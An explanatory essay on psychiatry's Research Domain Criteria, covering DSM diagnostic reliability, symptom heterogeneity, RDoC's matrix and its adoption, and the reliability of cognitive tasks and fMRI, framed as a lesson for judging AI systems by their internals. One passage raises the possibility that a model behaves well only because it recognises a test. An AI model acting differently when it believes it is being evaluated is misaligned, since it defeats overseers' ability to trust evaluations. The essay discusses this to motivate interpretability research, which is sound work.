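# Psychiatry's Research Domain Criteria and what their record predicts for judging AI systems by their internals

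## Symptom-based diagnosis and the proposal to replace it

The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) are a framework for studying mental disorders through functions of brain and behaviour, such as working memory or the response to threat, instead of lists of symptoms. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began work on it in 2009. By then, many researchers had lost confidence in the symptom-based handbook that most of them used, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). They hoped that research on mechanisms would eventually yield diagnoses closer to those in the rest of medicine, where a doctor can often identify what has gone wrong in the body and choose a treatment to match.

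Through the framework, NIMH has spent more than fifteen years trying to move from judging mental disorders by their outward signs to judging them by their inner workings. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now want to make the same move with their models.

### How a DSM diagnosis works

To diagnose major depression, a psychiatrist who follows the DSM looks for nine symptoms: depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure in almost all activities; a marked change in weight or appetite; insomnia or sleeping too much; visible agitation or slowing; fatigue; worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding; and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The patient must have at least five, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. Apart from weight change and thoughts of death, the symptoms must last most of the day,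 every day, for at least two weeks.

*Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), a comparison of the two latest editions by the US agency for substance abuse and mental health services (SAMHSA), lists further conditions. The symptoms must cause real distress or get in the way of work or social life, and they must not come from a drug or a medical condition such as an underactive thyroid. A past manic episode also rules out the diagnosis.

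A psychiatrist diagnoses major depression by counting symptoms that the patient reports or other people observe, without a blood test or scan. Such a diagnosis is a symptom category, defined by a list of symptoms that leaves the cause open. Doctors call a set of signs and symptoms that occur together, whatever their cause, a syndrome, and major depression is a syndrome with a rule for how many symptoms a patient must have.

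### What the counting rule bought

The first two editions, DSM-I (1952) and DSM-II (1968), had no such rule. They described disorders without specific criteria, which left them open to interpretation, and according to *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* they were full of psychoanalytic theory. In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the new manual, Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues (2013) recall a common remark about those years that a patient's diagnosis depended mainly on which programme had trained the psychiatrist. The US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who more often diagnosed mood disorders.

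A group around the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze at Washington University in St Louis published explicit diagnostic criteria in 1972, and DSM-III adopted the approach in 1980. Its criteria were operational, meaning each disorder had a checklist and a threshold that any trained clinician could apply in the same way.

The aim was reliability: how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another assessor makes it. Psychiatrists usually express it as kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for lucky matches:

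κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30, but only 15 patients get the diagnosis from both. The clinicians agree on 70 patients, the 15 they both diagnosed and the 55 neither did. Chance alone would produce agreement on 58 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58), so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Only half of the patients diagnosed by one clinician are also diagnosed by the other.

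Agreement between clinicians was much better under DSM-III than under the earlier editions, under which it had usually been fair or poor. *DSM-III field trials* (1979) covers the first phase of testing, in which clinicians assessed 281 adults. Kappa for the main psychiatric diagnoses was 0.78 when two clinicians took part in the same interview and 0.66 when each interviewed the patient separately.

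### Reliability and validity

Validity is how well a measurement or category captures the real condition behind it, and reliability does not guarantee it. Doctors can agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, yet a "fever disorder" would lump influenza with malaria. But validity does depend on reliability. If clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, a researcher who collects patients with that label has little hope of finding a shared cause. Since around 1970, psychiatrists have had tests of validity, such as whether a disorder has clear boundaries, whether it runs in families, and whether patients share a course of illness, a response to treatment and laboratory findings. DSM-III was never meant to pass these tests. Nemeroff and Weinberger credit it with rescuing the field from unreliability, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than establishing valid diagnoses.

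Tests of the fifth edition cast some doubt even on that achievement. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a study at eleven academic centres in which two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The team took consecutive patients and kept those with several disorders or unclear presentations, whom earlier trials had often left out. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a usable estimate, the team rated agreement "very good" for five (kappa of 0.60 to 0.79), "good" for nine (0.40 to 0.59), "questionable" for six (0.20 to 0.39) and "unacceptable" for three (below 0.20).

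| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (includes dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
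| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | about 0 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

The diagnosis of depression was about as reliable as in the invented clinic. Its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, and the DSM-5 team attributed the low figure to a harder and more realistic test. That is partly right. The DSM-III trials had also used ordinary interviews and aimed for representative patients, but in a third of cases both clinicians rated the same interview, and the DSM-III team pooled rarer disorders into broad groups. Some of the fall in reliability from 1980 to 2013 must come from differences like these.

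Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*. They point out that the standard has dropped since the 1970s, when Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss, who helped develop kappa for psychiatry, accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory. Of the pooled DSM-5 figures, only the one for major neurocognitive disorder is above 0.7. Boberg and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 1,038 doctors in 19 countries each read one or two of nine written cases and chose a diagnosis from the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Agreement was 0.48 on a scale comparable to kappa, and two doctors picked the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Doctors judging the same case read the same text, so differences in interviewing cannot explain the disagreement, and years of experience made no significant difference.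 The choice of cases did affect agreement. Three of the nine described schizophrenia, and only 37% to 54% of doctors chose the reference diagnosis for those, compared with 94% for the bipolar case.

### Three complaints against the categories

Suppose clinicians agreed perfectly. Researchers would still have complained, first of all, that patients with the same diagnosis can have very little in common.

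A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms. There are 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, and 29 of them contain neither core symptom, which leaves 227 ways to qualify. An earlier study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients found 170 of these, as Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021) recount in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*. Two patients may share only one of the nine criteria, and they may meet even that one with opposite symptoms. As *Depression sum-scores don't add up* emphasises, the criteria for sleep, appetite and movement each cover opposites, so one patient may lie awake while the other sleeps all day. Counting such variants separately raises the number of possible combinations to as many as 10,377 by one method and 16,400 by another. *Transdiagnostic Approaches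 to Mental Health Problems* gives a figure of 636,120 combinations for PTSD.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as a separate symptom, and they include combinations that may never occur. Patients' reported symptoms are better evidence. Among 3,703 outpatients with depression, researchers found 1,030 distinct symptom profiles, an average of 3.6 patients per profile, and the most common profile accounted for under 2% of the sample. Different symptoms do not prove different causes, since influenza also varies from person to person, but influenza cases share a virus and depression is defined only by its list of symptoms.

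A clinician can narrow a DSM diagnosis by adding a "specifier" such as melancholic features, which requires extra symptoms like early waking or a mood that does not lift at good news. In a study of 2,496 patients from a large US treatment trial, Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found that symptoms varied about as much among patients with melancholic features as among those without. The 1,053 melancholic patients had 646 different symptom profiles (0.61 per patient), and the other 1,443 had 891 (0.62 per patient).

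Conversely, one patient often receives several diagnoses, which psychiatrists call comorbidity. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* reports that about 45% of patients with a diagnosis meet the criteria for more than one. At the Houston site of the DSM-5 trials, 47% of the clinic's patients qualified for PTSD, 34% for major depression and 26% for alcohol use disorder, and the shares for all diagnostic groups added up to about 150%. Of 39 patients enrolled there for mild brain injury, 37 received a PTSD diagnosis from at least one clinician, a higher rate than among patients enrolled for PTSD.

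Comorbidity affects reliability. One clinician may work through every checklist and record four disorders, while a colleague decides that PTSD accounts for everything. Agreement on PTSD then looks high and agreement on depression looks poor, as happened at Houston. DSM-III limited this problem with a hierarchy in which a more severe disorder, such as schizophrenia, displaced a lesser one, such as generalized anxiety. Some of the apparent agreement in 1980 therefore came from a rule against recording the second diagnosis. Later editions dropped much of the hierarchy because it discarded useful information about patients.

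A diagnosis does help a doctor choose a drug, and critics sometimes overstate their complaints about treatment, the area where those complaints matter most to patients. Nemeroff and Weinberger note that lithium is nearly curative for many people with bipolar disorder but is not an effective antipsychotic, and that stimulants help most people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but tend to make psychosis worse. However, doctors can seldom predict from a diagnosis which patients will respond. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* interprets the trials as showing that antidepressants do not outperform placebo for the majority of patients with depression, and a patient who does not respond to one drug usually moves on to the next by trial and error. McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025), in *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, describe matching treatments to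 individual patients as still almost completely aspirational.

### Classifying by mechanism

McGorry and colleagues attribute these failures to syndromes not matching causes. Different processes can produce the same syndrome, and one process can produce several syndromes. If they are right, rearranging the symptom lists will not fix the failures, and researchers need to start from the processes.

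Bruce Cuthbert, the psychologist who led the RDoC workgroup, drew roughly that conclusion. In *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders*, NIMH's own history of the project, he recalls urging the institute's director, Thomas Insel, in 2008 to study functions such as fear, working memory and reward, because they cut across the existing disorders. NIMH had already set itself the goal of finding new ways to classify disorders by "dimensions of observable behavior and neurobiological measures", though only for research purposes. Insel, who announced in 2013 that the institute's research would turn away from DSM categories, saw better diagnosis as the eventual goal.

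The proposal relies mostly on three ideas from neuroscience. One is the neural circuit, a set of connected brain regions or cells that together carry out a function. The circuit for responding to threat, for example, includes the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, and parts of the frontal cortex that help regulate it.

Researchers usually observe such circuits in living people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active nerve cells draw in oxygen-rich blood, which slightly changes the magnetic signal a few seconds later, so the scanner measures nerve activity indirectly. Researchers compare the signal between tasks, or they look for regions whose signals rise and fall together while a person lies at rest and take that as a sign that the regions are connected.

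A biomarker is an objectively measured characteristic that indicates a biological process, a disease or a response to treatment, as blood sugar does for diabetes. It can be useful without being the cause of anything. Nemeroff and Weinberger report that those who launched the DSM-5 process clearly hoped to include biomarkers for the major disorders. None was good enough, and the American Psychiatric Association now hopes to include biological measures in a future edition.

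The proposal, in short, is to classify by mechanism and not by symptom. Two people with depression might turn out to have different disorders, one involving a weak response to reward and the other an excessive response to threat. Someone with three DSM diagnoses might have one underlying fault. For this to work, researchers have to do six things:

1. Define a function, and the circuit that carries it out, precisely enough that different laboratories mean the same thing by it.
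2. Measure it in individual people, with a task, scan or questionnaire that gives much the same answer on a second occasion.
3. Link the measurement to symptoms that patients actually have.
4. Subdivide patients by the measurement, into groups that reappear when someone looks in a new sample.
5. Predict which treatment will help which patient.
6. Intervene on the circuit and show that the patient gets better because of it.

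At a webinar summarised in *RDOC at 10*, an account by the Association for Psychological Science, Vanderbilt University psychologist Autumn Kujawa described a long-running study of more than 600 children. Researchers recorded the brain's electrical response to reward when the children were nine and asked them at twelve how responsive to reward they were. The two measures did not correlate. The three-year gap may be the whole explanation, since children change a lot in that time. Or the recording and the questionnaire may capture different things, in which case someone has to decide which of them measures "reward responsiveness" before any later step makes sense. The steps don't always have to happen in that order, though. A drug can work before anyone understands why, and a blood test could predict who will benefit from it without revealing anything about a brain circuit.

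In AI safety, the argument is about what could justify a claim that a model is, say, honest. Honesty in this sense is a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, including untested ones. Developers mostly rely on behavioural evidence, meaning what the model does or says across situations. But a model might behave well because it has good dispositions or because it recognises a test, and the transcripts could look the same. Some researchers therefore hold that only evidence about a model's internals can support claims about its dispositions. Current AI models are neural networks, programs that acquire their abilities through training, and these researchers look to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal components and computations. On this view, behavioural tests are roughly analogous to the DSM's symptom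 lists, and more of them would not help.

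## How the Research Domain Criteria framework works

NIMH committed to classifying by mechanism before it had a scheme for doing so. In *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, Cuthbert and Insel (2013) list four aims under that goal in the institute's 2008 strategic plan: to bring clinical and basic scientists together to identify components of behaviour that several disorders may share, to determine each component's range from normal to abnormal, to develop reliable and valid measures of the components, and to integrate the genetic, neural, behavioural and environmental factors involved.

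Cuthbert did not know about the goal when he suggested much the same idea to Insel that autumn. According to NIMH, Insel's senior adviser called Cuthbert a few weeks later to ask whether he would take a sabbatical from the University of Minnesota to help lead the project, and he ended up joining the institute full time.

An internal working group began in 2009 and spent more than a year on the overall design. In 2010 NIMH published a series of articles that introduced five broad areas of functioning, or domains. The group then held a workshop on each domain, with 30 to 40 experts at a time, and finished the series in 2012. (NIMH dates the first workshop to 2011 in its history of the project and to 2010 in its *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.)

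The experts had to decide which functions belonged in a domain, define each one and list ways of measuring it. NIMH calls such a function a construct, a psychologists' term for something that researchers infer from several kinds of data and expect to revise. Each construct needed strong evidence both that it was a real function of behaviour and that a specific biological system, such as a brain circuit, carried it out. Several nominations failed, either because nobody could pair the function with a circuit or because the experts could not agree on what the circuit was for.

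NIMH never specified how strong "strong evidence" had to be, so much depended on the participants' judgement. In *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*, Morris, Sanislow and colleagues (2022), who are leaders of the framework, accept that critics can reasonably call the criteria under-specified.

### The matrix

NIMH laid out the results in a table that it calls the matrix. Each row is a construct, grouped with others in its domain, and each column is a unit of analysis, meaning a class of measurement such as genes or behaviour. At the end of the workshops the matrix had 23 constructs:

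| Domain | What it covers | Constructs in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative valence | Responses to unpleasant things | Acute threat ("fear"), potential threat ("anxiety"), sustained threat, loss, frustrative nonreward |
| Positive valence | Responses to rewarding things | Approach motivation, initial responsiveness to reward, sustained responsiveness to reward, reward learning, habit |
| Cognitive systems | Thinking and perceiving | Attention, perception, working memory, declarative memory, language behaviour, cognitive control |
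| Social processes | Dealing with other people | Affiliation and attachment, social communication, understanding of self, understanding of others |
| Arousal and regulation | Alertness and bodily rhythms | Arousal, biological rhythms, sleep-wake |

Some of the names are unclear, such as "frustrative nonreward", which is how a person reacts when repeated effort does not bring the expected reward. In 2018 NIMH added a sixth domain, sensorimotor systems, which includes the control of movement. A workgroup of its advisory council oversaw that addition and a reorganisation of the positive valence constructs.

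There are seven units of analysis: genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. NIMH also lists paradigms, the experimental set-ups that researchers can use to study a construct. To see how the columns fit together, take reward valuation, the process of working out how much a possible reward is worth. Carcone and Ruocco (2017), in *Six Years of Research*, a review of the first studies, give dopamine and serotonin as its entries under molecules. The other units are easy to illustrate:

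- For genes, a researcher might look for variants that affect how the brain handles dopamine.
- For cells, she might record from the nerve cells that release it, usually in an animal.
- For circuits, she could scan the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that becomes active when a person expects a reward.
- For physiology, she could use sensors on the scalp to pick up the brain's electrical response to a win.
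- For behaviour, she could count how often someone chooses a hard task with a large payment over an easy one with a small payment.
- For self-report, she could ask people how much they look forward to things and enjoy them.

If reward valuation is one function with one circuit behind it, these measurements should correlate with one another, but sometimes they do so only in part. Arrondo and colleagues, whose study Carcone and Ruocco review, scanned patients with schizophrenia, patients with depression and healthy volunteers while they waited for a possible payment. The ventral striatum was less active in both groups of patients than in the volunteers, which is the sort of shared fault that RDoC's founders hoped to find. Weaker activity correlated with more self-reported anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, among patients with schizophrenia but not among patients with depression, although anhedonia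 is a core symptom of depression. The diagnosis therefore still carried information that the construct did not.

### The seven pillars

Cuthbert and Insel summed up the differences between RDoC and the diagnostic manuals in seven points, or "pillars":

1. Researchers start from what basic science has established about normal functions and ask how those functions break down. With the DSM, they start from symptoms and work back.
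2. They treat each function as a dimension that runs from normal to abnormal. Trouble may lie at either end, since a complete lack of fear may go with aggression or psychopathy. Symptoms may also worsen suddenly at a tipping point instead of in step with the function.
3. They need reliable measures that work along the whole dimension. Most existing scales suit either healthy personalities or clinical symptoms, so they are poor at picking up mild or passing problems. With better ones, doctors could set cut-offs for treatment as they do for blood pressure, and move them as evidence came in.
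4. They recruit and group participants in new ways, without relying on a diagnosis.
5. They give behaviour and neural circuits equal weight.
6. They concentrate on constructs with solid evidence behind them, so RDoC leaves out much of what the DSM covers.
7. They add, split or drop constructs as the evidence changes. NIMH can afford to do this because no insurance payment, court case or disability claim depends on RDoC.

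Under the second pillar, NIMH tells researchers to assume, as a working assumption, that people vary along a dimension, but it allows for categories if the data show a natural break between groups. The third pillar was partly a promise of future work, and NIMH later found that many of the available tasks lacked basic data on their reliability.

### One study, designed two ways

The fourth pillar makes the most practical difference. Suppose a team wants to know whether depression involves a weak response to reward.

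In the conventional design, the team recruits 60 patients who have at least five of the nine symptoms, turns away anyone with four, and adds 60 volunteers with no psychiatric history. Everyone plays a game for small payments in the scanner. The diagnosis is the independent variable, meaning that it sorts people into the groups the team compares. The result is a difference between two averages, such as a 10% weaker response in the patients' ventral striatum.

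That average may not describe any of the patients. If a third of them responded 30% less than the volunteers and the rest responded normally, the team would still report 10%. A drug company that read the paper might then test a reward-boosting drug on patients with depression, two-thirds of whom responded normally to reward.

An RDoC team would first choose a sample, which might include everyone who comes to a mood clinic, whatever their diagnosis, and people from the community, including some with mild symptoms or a past illness. It would then choose an independent variable, which can come from any unit of analysis. The variable might be each person's score on a task that measures how hard they will work for a reward. The team would also measure activity in the ventral striatum, self-reported loss of pleasure, and how well people cope at work and at home.

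In this design, a result is a relation across the whole sample. The team might find that people with lower scores have weaker brain responses and enjoy things less, whether they have depression, PTSD or no diagnosis. It might also find a point on the scale below which people start to struggle. The sample includes the patient with four symptoms, whom the conventional study misses.

The RDoC design can make results hard to compare. Two teams that both study reward may sample different people and sort them by different tasks. A symptom checklist, despite its faults, gives them a common starting point. A relation between a task and a brain signal also does not establish who is ill or what a doctor should treat.

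Morris and colleagues describe a study of patients with anxiety disorders that shows what the approach can find. Researchers asked patients to imagine scenes that they personally feared, measured their heart rate and startle response, and ranked them by how strongly they reacted. Impairment in daily life rose almost steadily as reactions got weaker, the opposite of what we would expect if anxiety were simply too much fear. About 70% of the strongest reactors had a disorder of focused fear, such as a specific phobia, and a similar share of the weakest had a disorder such as generalized anxiety. Morris and colleagues call the link with diagnosis modest, but matching about 70% of patients at each end is fairly good for symptom-based categories.

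### How NIMH pressed for adoption

Researchers had good reasons to stay with the DSM. Cuthbert (2022), in *Research Domain Criteria (RDoC)*, recalls that peer reviewers gave high priority to established disorders when judging grant applications. Drug companies also ran trials and sought approval by diagnosis. A scientist who proposed to study reward in patients with different diagnoses risked getting no funding.

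NIMH therefore offered funding specifically for such work. Its *RDoC Funding Opportunities* lists an early call for "dimensional approaches" to classifying psychiatric disorders, and others for work on eating disorders, new analyses of existing data and computational definitions of behaviour. By 2022 the institute had published 17 of these calls.

NIMH has no separate funding for RDoC apart from the special calls for applications. RDoC applications go through the same divisions as all others and mostly to the ordinary review panels. Applicants may still study a DSM disorder, but NIMH tells them that translational projects focused on one need to address the differences among patients who share the diagnosis. This requirement may matter as much as the special calls, because it also affects researchers who have no interest in RDoC. Separately, NIMH began to require clinical trials to test whether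 a treatment changes a target specified in advance.

Most psychiatrists learned of the framework from a blog post, *Transforming Diagnosis*, which Insel published in April 2013, a few weeks before the American Psychiatric Association released DSM-5. The Health Care Blog reposted it. Insel called the DSM at best a dictionary, reliable but lacking validity, and compared it to a system that diagnosed people by the nature of their chest pain or the quality of their fever. The sentence that made the news was "NIMH will be re-orienting its research away from DSM categories." He suggested that clinical trials might enrol every patient in a mood clinic instead of only those who met strict criteria for depression.

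Insel was more careful in the rest of the post. He admitted that NIMH did not yet have the data to design a system based on biomarkers or cognitive performance, and described RDoC as a way of collecting that data. He also said that RDoC was not a clinical tool for now.

Insel's main argument was that when psychiatrists reject a biomarker for failing to pick out a DSM category, it is like rejecting the electrocardiogram because many patients with chest pain have normal traces. He was right that a flawed category makes a poor test of a biomarker. But cardiologists could check the electrocardiogram against something other than chest pain, such as a damaged heart. Psychiatrists have no equivalent for most mental disorders, so a biomarker that does not match the symptoms might reflect a truer category or might be noise. Insel proposed to settle this by studying how all the data cluster and how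 those clusters relate to treatment response, but that work had hardly begun.

*RDoC more than a decade later*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins, quotes a complaint, in a letter from that year, that the press and bloggers had quickly labelled the announcement an "abandonment" of the DSM. In May, NIMH and the American Psychiatric Association said in a joint statement that the DSM and RDoC were complementary and that the DSM was still the guide for clinical diagnosis.

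The post caused some resentment. For *Psychiatry and the Sociology of Novelty*, Pickersgill (2019) interviewed 16 leading figures in American and British mental health research, including officials, journal editors and department heads. A former NIMH leader praised RDoC for freeing researchers from the "cognitive tyranny" of DSM categories, and several others called it exciting or courageous. But interviewees complained that NIMH had imposed it from above, that it relied too heavily on neurobiology and that it was remote from clinical practice. A senior British psychiatrist called it "a bit of a damp squib". The views of such a small, eminent group may not match those of ordinary researchers.

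### From disorders of brain circuits to a looser framework

Critics and supporters of RDoC have often argued about different versions of it. Insel, Cuthbert and others wrote in a 2010 paper in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins, that RDoC "conceptualizes mental illnesses as brain disorders", and that researchers could address them as "disorders of brain circuits". The framework focused primarily on neural circuitry, and researchers were to work upwards from it to clinical differences between people, or downwards to genes and molecules.

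In their 2022 reappraisal, Morris and colleagues put development and environment alongside the domains and units of analysis. They reject the charge of reductionism, arguing in part that NIMH chose the term "units of analysis" over "levels of analysis" to avoid ranking one kind of evidence above another. The 2010 paper, however, had used "levels" and treated the circuit as the focal one.

They also now want investigators to treat the matrix's contents as examples and to concentrate on the principles. Science moves too fast for NIMH to keep evaluating new constructs, they write, and the matrix could become another prescriptive system of the sort it was supposed to help researchers escape. They deny that RDoC is an alternative to the DSM. Its constructs do not necessarily define valid clinical conditions, and researchers would need to do further work to turn any finding into a diagnosis.

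Psychiatry at the Margins blames Insel for the early language and describes the later papers as humbler and wiser. That is partly right, since Cuthbert and Insel had already insisted in 2013 on giving behaviour equal weight and had allowed researchers to study constructs outside the matrix. RDoC's leaders had also said from the start that it was for research. They have mostly dropped their confidence about where the research would lead. In 2013, Insel described the project as a plan to transform clinical practice and expected it to take about a decade. Nine years later, Morris and colleagues set no timeframe and hoped to inform future manuals. Readers will find RDoC a reasonable success so far if they judge it by the 2022 goals, but they will ask what patients have gained if they hold it to Insel's.

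### Uptake and status in 2026

Researchers took up the framework slowly at first. When Carcone and Ruocco searched the literature in April 2016, they found 330 records that mentioned RDoC but only 48 empirical studies that used it. Twenty of those studies examined negative valence, 18 cognitive systems and 12 positive valence, while social processes and arousal were each the sole focus of two. By 2022, according to Morris and colleagues, projects funded through the dedicated calls had produced more than a thousand papers.

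Scientists may simply have learned which words win grants. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that European and British funders have backed similar research. That is decent evidence that the ideas appeal beyond NIMH's applicants, though one eminent British psychiatrist told Pickersgill that RDoC was "not worth bothering about" because he had no American funding.

Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, used a language model to classify 8,897 NIMH grants from their titles and abstracts. The grants began between 2003 and 2023 and were worth $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. The model identified which RDoC domains each grant addressed and whether it was transdiagnostic, meaning that it cut across existing diagnostic categories. Perlis scored samples of 150 abstracts himself without seeing the model's answers,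 and his scores agreed fairly well with the model's, with kappas from 0.64 to 0.83.

About a fifth of the grants were transdiagnostic, and their share rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. The share on positive valence rose by about half a point a year, and the shares on most other domains rose by less. Perlis concludes that NIMH's emphasis on RDoC had the intended effect. It probably had some of that effect, but his figures are average rates of change over a period that began six years before RDoC, and he had no similar funder to compare with NIMH. He also could not see the applications NIMH turned down.

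Transdiagnostic grants produced about 2.4 more publications each than other grants, after adjustment for size, type and starting year. The average was about 11 per grant. But their odds of leading to a patent were only 0.37 times those of other grants. Patents are a crude measure, since only 229 of all the grants led to one, and a useful change in clinical practice may never involve a patent. Still, the aim was new treatments, and publication counts are a poor measure of progress toward them.

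In 2021 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIMH's parent agency, invited projects that would use computational methods to test whether the matrix's constructs are valid, about a decade after experts had chosen them. Quah, Jo and colleagues studied that question in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, using brain scans made during tasks. They cite recent studies suggesting that the framework is too broad, or not specific enough, for the circuits it is meant to capture.

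RDoC is still running in 2026. NIMH welcomes applications for RDoC projects even when no dedicated call is open, and it says the framework is not for diagnosing patients. Clinicians still use the DSM, but its publisher, the American Psychiatric Association, has moved closer to RDoC's approach. In January the association released five papers on the manual's future. *Updating the DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that the association proposes to organise the next edition around four areas: the patient's circumstances, biological factors including biomarkers, the diagnoses themselves, and features such as anxiety that cut across them.

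## Whether the tasks and scans measure the constructs reliably

If the next DSM includes biomarkers, a patient's result will have to stay about the same from one month to the next unless the patient has changed. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability. RDoC depends heavily on it because researchers place people on a dimension from normal to abnormal, and each person's position needs to be roughly the same when measured again.

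For scores such as reaction times, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the spread in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance measures spread. The variance between sessions covers changes that affect everyone, such as getting faster with practice, and the error variance covers random changes in individuals. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.59 fair, 0.6 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

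### The reliability paradox

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word and ignore the word itself. They are slower when the two conflict, as with the word "red" in blue ink. This effect appeared every time in a project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories. The task looks like an ideal test of cognitive control, one of RDoC's constructs.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, checked whether seven such tasks also give stable scores for individuals. They recruited 154 students in three groups, gave each group three or four of the tasks, and repeated them about three weeks later. The average effects were mostly the familiar ones. The students' individual scores were much less stable:

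| Measure | ICC |
|---|---|
| Sensation seeking (questionnaire) | 0.87 to 0.91 across the three groups |
| Pressing a key when told not to (go/no-go task) | 0.76 in both groups |
| Slowing from conflicting colour words (Stroop task) | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Slowing from distracting arrows (flanker task) | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Time needed to cancel a response (stop-signal task) | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Speed advantage for large letters over the small letters that compose them | 0 |

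These figures depend on how much students differ from one another as well as on measurement error. In the first group, the typical error was 15 milliseconds for a student's flanker score and 24 milliseconds for raw reaction time on easy trials. The flanker score still had the lower ICC, 0.40 compared with 0.74, because students differed very little in how much the arrows slowed them and a lot in their general speed.

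Suppose the true slowing varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. Leaving aside changes between sessions, the ICC is 10² / (10² + 15²), or about 0.31. If the standard deviation between people were 30 milliseconds, the same error would give an ICC of 0.80.

Over the decades, experimenters have kept the tasks on which people vary little, because these let them detect the average effect with few participants. This small spread makes a task dependable in experiments but poor at measuring how individuals differ.

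Hedge and colleagues found similarly weak reliability for most tasks when they compared two halves of the same session, so changes in the students over three weeks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The students also gave stable scores on a questionnaire that psychologists designed to tell people apart.

Psychologists have had some success in redesigning the tasks to be more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests* reports that a modified flanker task and a combined task each gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials, whereas Hedge and colleagues had used 720 trials for the flanker task. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, a study of more than 250 people, reliability rose with the number of trials, but some functions may need testing on more than one day before the scores reflect a stable trait.

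*Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that low reliability affects comparisons between groups, although some researchers have concluded that it matters only for ranking individuals. Measurement error widens the spread of scores within each group, so the gap between patients and healthy volunteers looks smaller relative to that spread. Low reliability is therefore also a problem for the conventional design that RDoC was meant to improve on.

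### Brain scans

Brain scans have the same problem. Researchers designed fMRI tasks to produce a strong average response in a particular region, such as the amygdala when people look at frightened or angry faces. They then used the same tasks to study differences between people, assuming that someone whose amygdala responds more strongly is more sensitive to threat.

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments from 56 articles in which researchers had scanned people twice on the same task. The experiments covered 66 tasks and about a thousand people. In the 77 experiments that reported all their results, the average intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.397 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.46). The other 13 reported only ICCs above some minimum, so their average of 0.705 overstates the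 method's reliability.

The 77 experiments had a median sample of only 17 people. Elliott and colleagues therefore added data from two large projects that had scanned some participants twice: 45 people in the Human Connectome Project, a US study of healthy adults, and 20 in a long-running study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand. Across 11 common tasks, the ICCs for the tasks' target regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. Elliott and colleagues concluded that common task-fMRI measures are not currently suitable for discovering biomarkers or studying individual differences.

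Regions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gave more reliable results than regions beneath it. This is a problem for RDoC studies of threat and reward, which rely on two of those deeper regions, the amygdala and the ventral striatum.

Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable* that reliability depends on the measure. Their preprint, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, objected to the small samples, the choice of tasks and the dated practice of averaging the signal over one region. Newer multivariate measures combine signals from many parts of the brain, using weights that a computer has learned. Kragel and colleagues cited several with short-term ICCs above 0.75, including one for pain that Han, Ashar and colleagues (2021) tested on 295 people in eight studies in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the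 fMRI-based Neurologic Pain Signature*. They also argued that some biomarkers do not need to rank people. For example, a scan that shows whether a drug has reduced someone's pain only has to track changes within that person.

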